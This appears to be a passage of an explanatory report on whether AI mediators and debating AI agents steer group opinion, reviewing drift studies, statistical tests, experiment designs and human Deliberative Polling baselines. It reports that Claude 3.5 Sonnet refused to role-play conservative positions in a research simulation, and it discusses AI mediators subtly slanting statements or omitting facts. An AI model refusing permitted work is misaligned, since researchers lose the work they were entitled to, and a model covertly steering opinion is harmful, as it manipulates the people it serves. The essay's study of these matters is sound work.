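On some platforms, people are absent from most of the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes one where an AI agent interviews its user, then joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. If the models drift during a conversation, that could directly affect the result.

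*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) tested for such drift by simulating echo chambers. The researchers told two copies of a model to hold the same strong opinion on an issue such as abortion, gun control or healthcare, and had them exchange 20 messages. Since the copies agreed from the start, there was no reason for either to change its position. The study covered nine models, eight issues and two political sides, with 50 conversations for each combination. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused to play conservatives.

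Conservative agents often began to express liberal positions, sometimes after only a few messages, while the reverse was much rarer. When the researchers asked each agent directly how far it agreed with a statement, most answered in line with their instructions, so a questionnaire would have missed most of the drift.

The size of the drift is less certain. A second model judged the stance of every message, and when it detected a change, the researchers updated the agent's instructions to match, so one misjudged message could cause a real change of position. The results also depended on which model was the judge. In conversations about climate change between copies of a Mixtral model, the original judge found drift in 92 percent of conservative pairs and no liberal ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash found drift in 93 percent of conservative pairs and 30 percent of liberal ones, a smaller imbalance. On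 climate change, moving away from a conservative script may also mean moving toward the scientific consensus, although this would not explain drift on abortion or marijuana. The nine models tested are also now old.

Drift could come from the conversation itself or from an opinion that the model already had. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds and measured their opinions from −2 to +2 after each round. In simplified form, their model of how agent A moves is

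change in A = α × (B's opinion − A's opinion) + β × (model's default opinion − A's opinion)

The first term is the effect of interaction, and the second is what the researchers call topic bias. Their full model also includes a tendency to agree with any statement, a pull toward whatever the first speaker said, and a gradual weakening of every effect.

In an invented example, A starts at −2 and B at 0, the model's default is +1, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. Interaction moves A up by 0.4 and B down by 0.4, so the agents converge but their average stays at −1. Topic bias moves A up by 0.9 and B up by 0.3, which raises the average to −0.4. The drift therefore comes from the model's default, which plays the same role as the unseen neighbour in the network model.

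Topic bias was the largest influence in most of the six models tested, followed by interaction. Opinions mostly settled after one or two rounds. The team also trained copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, with a different level of agreement for each copy. The opinion the agents converged on shifted accordingly.

Groups of agents do not always settle on one view. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that formed their own social networks clustered with like-minded agents and became polarized on political issues. Who talks to whom may affect the agents' views as much as the model's default opinion does.

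### A thousand groups, one mediator

If a thousand groups all use the same language model as a mediator, its slant on a given issue is likely to recur across them. Human mediators have slants too, and an individual mediator may well distort a discussion more than the model would. But if the groups have different human mediators, their slants will differ and may partly cancel out.

Suppose each mediator typically shifts its group by 5 points on a 100-point scale, with shifts to the left and right equally likely. The typical shift in the average across all groups, shown in the table, depends on the correlation between the mediators' slants, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

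| Correlation between slants | Average of 10 groups | Average of 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

Adding groups makes the overall error almost disappear if the mediators' slants are unrelated, but makes no difference if the slants are identical. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves an error of 1.6 points after a thousand groups, so human mediators would offer much less protection if they shared a profession, a social background or a training course. No published study appears to have measured how closely human mediators' slants agree, so the case for their advantage here rests on arithmetic and plausible assumption.

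Opposing biases also cancel out only in the overall result. If one council's human mediator favours developers and another's favours their opponents, a national average may look fair, but both councils get a distorted account of their residents' views.

Using several different models may not solve the problem, because their errors are often similar, as they were when Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models rewrite posts. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT never significantly changed readers' impressions of a writer in opposite directions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each HABERMOLT discussion were. The similarity score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users, and 0.747 for opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which probably ran on a wider range of models. It fell to 0.649 when agents first interviewed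 their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. Asking people what they think may therefore increase variety more than adding another model.

Some models differ in slant, as Grok and GPT did when they picked candidates. An organizer could combine models with opposite slants on a particular issue, but would have to measure those slants first, and again whenever a developer updated a model.

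Small shared shifts matter most when opinion is closely divided. If a shared slant raises support for a proposal from 50 to 54 percent, about 57 percent of randomly formed groups of five will have a majority in favour, up from 50 percent. In Science News, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, makes a similar point about elections, saying that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change a result.

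A shared slant does have the advantage of being easier to find and correct. A 2-point error is almost invisible in a single discussion, but it should stand out across a thousand discussions of the same question if there is a suitable comparison group. The operator could then correct one system, whereas a thousand human mediators with different slants would each have to be corrected separately.

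## How to tell genuine agreement from steering

If many groups discuss the same question and most of them shift the same way, the mediator is only one possible cause. Members may have heard good reasons that were new to them, or the larger side may have swayed the smaller one. Any of these could produce the same change in ratings, so researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the shift changes too.

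### What each explanation predicts

| | Better reasons | Pull of the majority | Slanted mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way groups move | Toward the better-argued position, with or without AI | Toward the larger side in each group | The way the mediator's statements lean |
| Who moves most | People who learn something new | Members of the smaller side | People who read the slanted statements |
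| If members don't know how many others agree | The shift stays | The shift gets smaller | The shift stays |
| If a different model writes the statements | The shift stays | The shift stays | The shift changes |

Real groups will rarely fit one column exactly. The larger side usually has more arguments as well as more people. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Cass Sunstein's theory of why groups become more extreme includes both factors. A majority can therefore win people over fairly, because it has more arguments, or by making it uncomfortable to disagree.

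Studies of discussions between people suggest that reasons influence opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people express during a discussion strongly predicts which way their group's opinion then moves, especially when they justify their statements well. *Deliberation and Learning*, by Luskin and Fishkin, reports that opinion change in Deliberative Polls often accompanies learning. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of the public before and after the participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in moderated small groups and question experts. Both findings are correlations, so they could partly reflect something else, such as confident people giving better justifications.

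Random assignment gives stronger evidence, because chance decides who hears whom. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* used it to study how the mix of people in a small group affected members' views on American fiscal policy. The results were more consistent with members persuading one another than with groups drifting to extremes.

Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, distinguish gross change, which includes everyone who moves, from net change, which is what remains after opposite moves cancel out. If 20 of 100 people switch to supporting a proposal and another 20 switch to opposing it, gross change is 40 percent and net change is zero. Steering would show up in net change, so many people can change their minds under a mediator that isn't steering them.

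### The developers' test for bias

Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements explained the shifts in the virtual citizens' assembly. They placed each statement on the embedding scale from their analysis of minority opinions, which runs from disagreement to agreement with a proposal. The ends of the scale are two opposite sentences, such as one in favour of raising taxes and one against. For each group, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, and called it the "agree bias".

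If slanted statements changed minds, more people should have switched to agreeing in groups with a higher agree bias. The estimated slope was positive, at 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.152). Its rough 95 percent interval is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.07 = −0.03 to 0.25

This range includes both no effect and a fairly large one. If both quantities are plain proportions, as the article's description suggests, a slope of 0.25 would mean that raising the share of agree-side statements from 50 to 75 percent led about six more people in every hundred to switch to agreeing, half the size of the assembly's shift on asylum. If the true slope were 0.11, a test this precise would give a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

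In the results section, the researchers accurately write that they "saw no evidence" that agree bias predicted opinion change. In the summary at the front of the article, they make a stronger claim that the test cannot establish, that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

Other evidence supports the developers. Opinion in the assembly also moved toward a traditionally right-wing position on national pride and did not move on Brexit, which a simple political push would not explain. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than those of human mediators to represent the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues also had a reason to expect groups to shift in the same direction without any bias. Habermas proposed that people who debate freely tend to arrive at a common stance, and the researchers gave every group the same nine questions partly to test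 this. They could therefore see a shared shift as a success, even if someone worried about steering would see it as a warning sign.

### What the test could miss

The slope comes from comparing groups, so it can miss a lean they all share, which is the kind of lean to expect when a single model writes for everyone. Suppose the machine put 80 percent of its statements on the "agree" side in every group, and this alone raised support by 12 points in each. All the groups would have the same score and the same shift, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

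The median can also be a misleading reference point. Suppose five group members' opinions score 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The median is 0.8 but the average is 0.66, so a fair compromise at the average would count as leaning toward "disagree". The majority would also pull the lone opponent toward agreeing. Groups like this would combine a low agree bias with a shift toward agreement, which could hide a real effect of slanted statements unless the analysis accounted for each group's starting balance of opinion.

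Agreeing can also be left-wing or right-wing, depending on the question. In Britain, agreeing to make asylum easier is left-wing, while agreeing to encourage national pride is more right-wing. A mediator that leaned left on both would have a high agree bias on asylum and a low one on national pride, so its average could look neutral. Researchers could recode the questions so that a high score always meant the left-wing answer. This would make a political lean visible in the averages without changing the slope within any one question.

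The scale also reduces the 768 numbers that the embedding model produces for each text to one, using only the combination that separates "yes" from "no". Two statements could both score 0.6 even if one explained the opponents' worries about housing and the other left them out, and that omission could change minds. The scale measures people's positions only roughly, and noise of this kind normally makes a slope look smaller than it is.

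Researchers who want to show that a mediator doesn't steer people should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. They can then call it harmless only if the whole interval falls below that limit. If the limit for the assembly had been a slope of 0.10, for example, the result would have been inconclusive, because the interval runs to 0.25.

### Better experiments

All the designs below would have groups discuss the same question, so that researchers can see whether opinion moves in a common direction.

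| Design | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups read one another's opinions but no group statement | The effect of the mediator's text | These groups may also put in less effort |
| Human mediators write for some groups | Whether the drift is specific to AI | Human mediators may share a slant |
| Different models receive the same opinions | The effect of the choice of model | All the models may share a slant |
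| The mediator also receives a mirror image of each group's opinions | Slant, as opposed to the pull of the majority | Many arguments have no exact opposite |
| Half the groups get the question in reverse | A tendency to favour "yes" | The two wordings may raise different issues |
| Researchers interview people again months later | Whether the change lasts | Fair persuasion can fade too |

The opinion exposure cohort in the Habermas Machine experiments followed the first design, but Tessler and colleagues used it to study agreement within groups. Giving a similar cohort the assembly's nine questions would show which way people's opinions shift when they only read one another's views. Its members should also write critiques and spend as long on the task as the assembly's participants did, so that the group statement is the only difference.

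In the design with human mediators, some groups would read only statements written by people. Parisi and colleagues left human facilitators out of their charity experiments partly because facilitators differ from one another. Those differences would be useful in a study of steering because they show how much slant groups already accept from people. An AI mediator that shifts opinion by 3 points is less worrying if human mediators typically shift it by 5, though the AI's shift may be the same in every group.

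Researchers can start testing different models without recruiting participants, by sending one group's opinions to several models and comparing the statements they write. They can then randomly assign new groups to the models whose statements differ most. They could also give a single model political instructions, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they checked their slant scores. If groups moved left with liberal instructions and right with conservative ones, that would show that slanted statements can move people, and roughly how much. Researchers could then compare both effects with that of the same model without political instructions. Participants would need a full explanation afterwards, since some would have read deliberately slanted text.

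A model may also respond to who is speaking. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org and ran nearly 150,000 controlled conversations. The models treated users with different politics differently even when those users defended the same position. To test a mediator for this, researchers could keep a member's argument the same, change only the signs of that person's politics, and check whether less of the argument appears in the group statement.

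Mirrored opinions make it possible to separate slant from the pull of the majority. Suppose three members support a proposal and two oppose it, and the mediator's statement scores 0.70, where 0.5 is neutral. Researchers then write a mirror group, with three opponents and two supporters whose arguments are equally long and strong. A mediator with no slant should give this group 0.30. If it gives 0.50 instead, then

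slant = (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 − 0.50 = 0.10

pull of the majority = (0.70 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.10

Half of the first statement's distance from neutral therefore came from the group and half from the mediator. This assumes that the two effects add together and that the scoring system treats both sides alike.

Reversing the question works similarly. Suppose agreement rises by 12 points when groups discuss making asylum easier, and falls by 4 points when they discuss making it harder. The real movement toward easier asylum is (12 + 4) / 2, or 8 points, and the tendency to say yes is (12 − 4) / 2, or 4 points. Brockers and colleagues used negated statements this way to study conversations between AI agents. They found that the tendency to agree was about as strong as the effect of the model's own opinion in a small Llama model, close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen. A result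 for one mediator may therefore not hold for another.

### How many people it takes

These experiments need far more people than the assembly had. Suppose researchers want to compare two mediators when 50 percent of people would agree with a proposal after using one and 55 percent after using the other. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people needed for each mediator is

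n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

This assumes that people answer independently, but members of the same group influence one another. If the correlation between members' answers is 0.1, a study with groups of five needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many people, or about 2,180 people in 436 groups for each mediator.

| Difference to detect | People per mediator, if independent | People per mediator, in groups of five |
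|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,180 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 540 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 | 234 |

Splitting the assembly's 200 participants between two mediators would have been enough to detect a difference of about 23 points, but a 12-point difference, the size of the shift on asylum, would usually have gone unnoticed.

Researchers can reduce the sample they need by adjusting for people's first ratings, which predict much of their second. If the correlation were 0.7, this would cut the required sample roughly in half. Having each group discuss several questions also helps. But researchers cannot reduce the sample by treating participants as independent. Parisi and colleagues used the group as the unit when they planned the size of their study of consensus, and anyone testing for steering should do the same in both the planning and the analysis.

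### Which way people move without AI

People who deliberate without AI often move in a common direction too. The most detailed example is America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues report that 523 registered voters completed the long weekend, in groups of about 13, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part. The agenda included 47 policy proposals, 26 of which sharply divided the parties. The table shows some of the largest shifts.

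| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% | Left |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% | Left |
| Keep protection for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% | Left |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% | Left |
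| Raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% | Right |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% | Right |

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), the control group's views hardly changed. On refugees, Democrats moved left too, and their opposition to accepting fewer refugees rose from 58 to 75 percent. The parties ended up closer together, but across the 26 divisive proposals, opinion also moved left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, and right on the economy.

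*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) found that participants in a 2009 Deliberative Poll became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change, compared with a control group. This makes the British assembly's shift toward easier asylum look less unusual. The American event in Dallas doesn't match the British result on the minimum wage, because support fell in Dallas and rose in Britain. However, the Dallas proposal was to double the national minimum wage, a much bigger step than the British proposal to raise it by an unstated amount.

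A rise in support can also be misleading when many people start out undecided. Before Denmark's 2000 vote on joining the euro, a Deliberative Poll raised support from 45 to 56 percent, but opposition also rose, from 37 to 43 percent, so the lead for joining grew by only 5 points. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* adds that at least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once.

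*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for a general pattern in 65 survey statements on which Deliberative Poll participants had significantly changed their views. Whether a statement was liberal or conservative did not predict which way opinion moved (correlation 0.02). Participants tended to move toward cosmopolitan statements, which look at issues across national borders (0.21), and perhaps toward egalitarian ones (0.17). The paper also reports a weak shift toward collectivist views (0.11, p = 0.09), but a correlation of that size across 65 statements is too small to produce that p-value. The sample left out statements on which opinion had not changed, and it was too small to rule out a modest political drift.

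Human deliberation can thus shift opinions in a particular direction without consistently favoring the left or the right. It is a useful baseline for AI mediators, but not a neutral one, because organizers choose the briefing materials and experts. In Dallas, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Those answers suggest that moderators didn't apply obvious pressure. But people who used slanted writing assistants usually failed to notice the slant, so a similar survey would be weak evidence that an AI mediator hadn't steered its group.

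*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses this baseline. It compares opinion changes after 4,088 conversations with six language models against the changes in earlier Deliberative Polls on the same questions. The two sets of changes were significantly correlated, which suggests that the models tended to move people in the same directions as human deliberation. But a correlation does not reflect constant differences, so the correlation would be the same if the models had pushed opinion on every question 5 points further toward agreement than the human events did. Unlike the human events, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. They were also one-to-one, so a mediator working with a group might behave differently.

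America in One Room also shows why later interviews are hard to interpret. After ten months, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and Fishkin and colleagues found no clear long-term effect compared with the control group. This does not mean the weekend had steered people, because they had since returned to their usual news and friends during a bitter election campaign. The researchers argue that a consultation should value what people think while the arguments are fresh. But voting intentions still differed a year later, when participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points and the control group favoured him by 4. The researchers attribute this difference to greater political engagement. Later interviews should therefore ask what people plan to do as well as what they think.

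### When accurate information changes minds

Suppose members of a group believe that their town library costs £900,000 a year, when it costs £300,000. The mediator corrects the figure, and support for closing the library falls. Whether this is steering depends on what one thinks a mediator is for.

Fishkin and colleagues use Deliberative Polls to find out what people would think under good conditions, which include accurate information and a chance to weigh competing arguments. By that standard, a shift that comes from correcting a mistake brings people closer to their considered opinion. But information alone may not be enough, because in earlier Deliberative Polls, people who received it without discussion changed their opinions little or not at all.

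A stricter view is that a mediator should only report what members think. Support for closure fell because of something the mediator added, so on this view the shift counts as steering even though the figure was right. Someone who holds this view can still want members to get the figure, but from a briefing or an expert they can question. The Habermas Machine fits this division of labour. It does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues recommend using it within a larger process that could include expert testimony, provided the testimony does not decide the outcome in advance.

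Other critics doubt that accuracy is enough, because someone still has to choose which facts to present. A mediator that corrected the library's cost but did not mention that visits had halved would say nothing false but still favour keeping it open. People on both sides of politics have made this kind of complaint about human deliberation. Gastil and colleagues quote the American judge Richard Posner, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class" behind the movement for deliberative democracy. They also cite the economist Dean Baker, who called a series of budget forums a "propaganda exercise" and criticized their materials and a conservative funder.

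Deliberation may favour some values even when the facts presented are balanced. Gastil and colleagues suggest that asking people to look for the common good could make them more receptive to collective solutions. They see no harm in deliberation making people more cosmopolitan, since broadening perspectives is one of its purposes. A nationalist might reasonably disagree, and learning that an AI mediator had only reproduced the effects of good human deliberation would not reassure them.

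The objection about selection is the most serious for AI mediators because members cannot see which facts the model left out. Telling them afterwards that the text was slanted may not help, since doing so in the autocomplete experiments did not undo the shift in people's opinions. Giving members the missing facts and asking for their opinions again would be more useful.

An experiment could also separate the effect of a fact from the effect of the mediator that delivers it. Some groups would learn the library's real cost from a briefing beforehand, others would learn it from the mediator, and the rest would get no correction. Suppose support for closure is 60 percent with no correction, 50 percent after the briefing and 44 percent after the mediator's version. The figure itself accounts for 10 points of the drop, and people can disagree about whether a mediator should supply it. The other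 6 points come from how the mediator presented the figure, and the figure's accuracy does not justify them.
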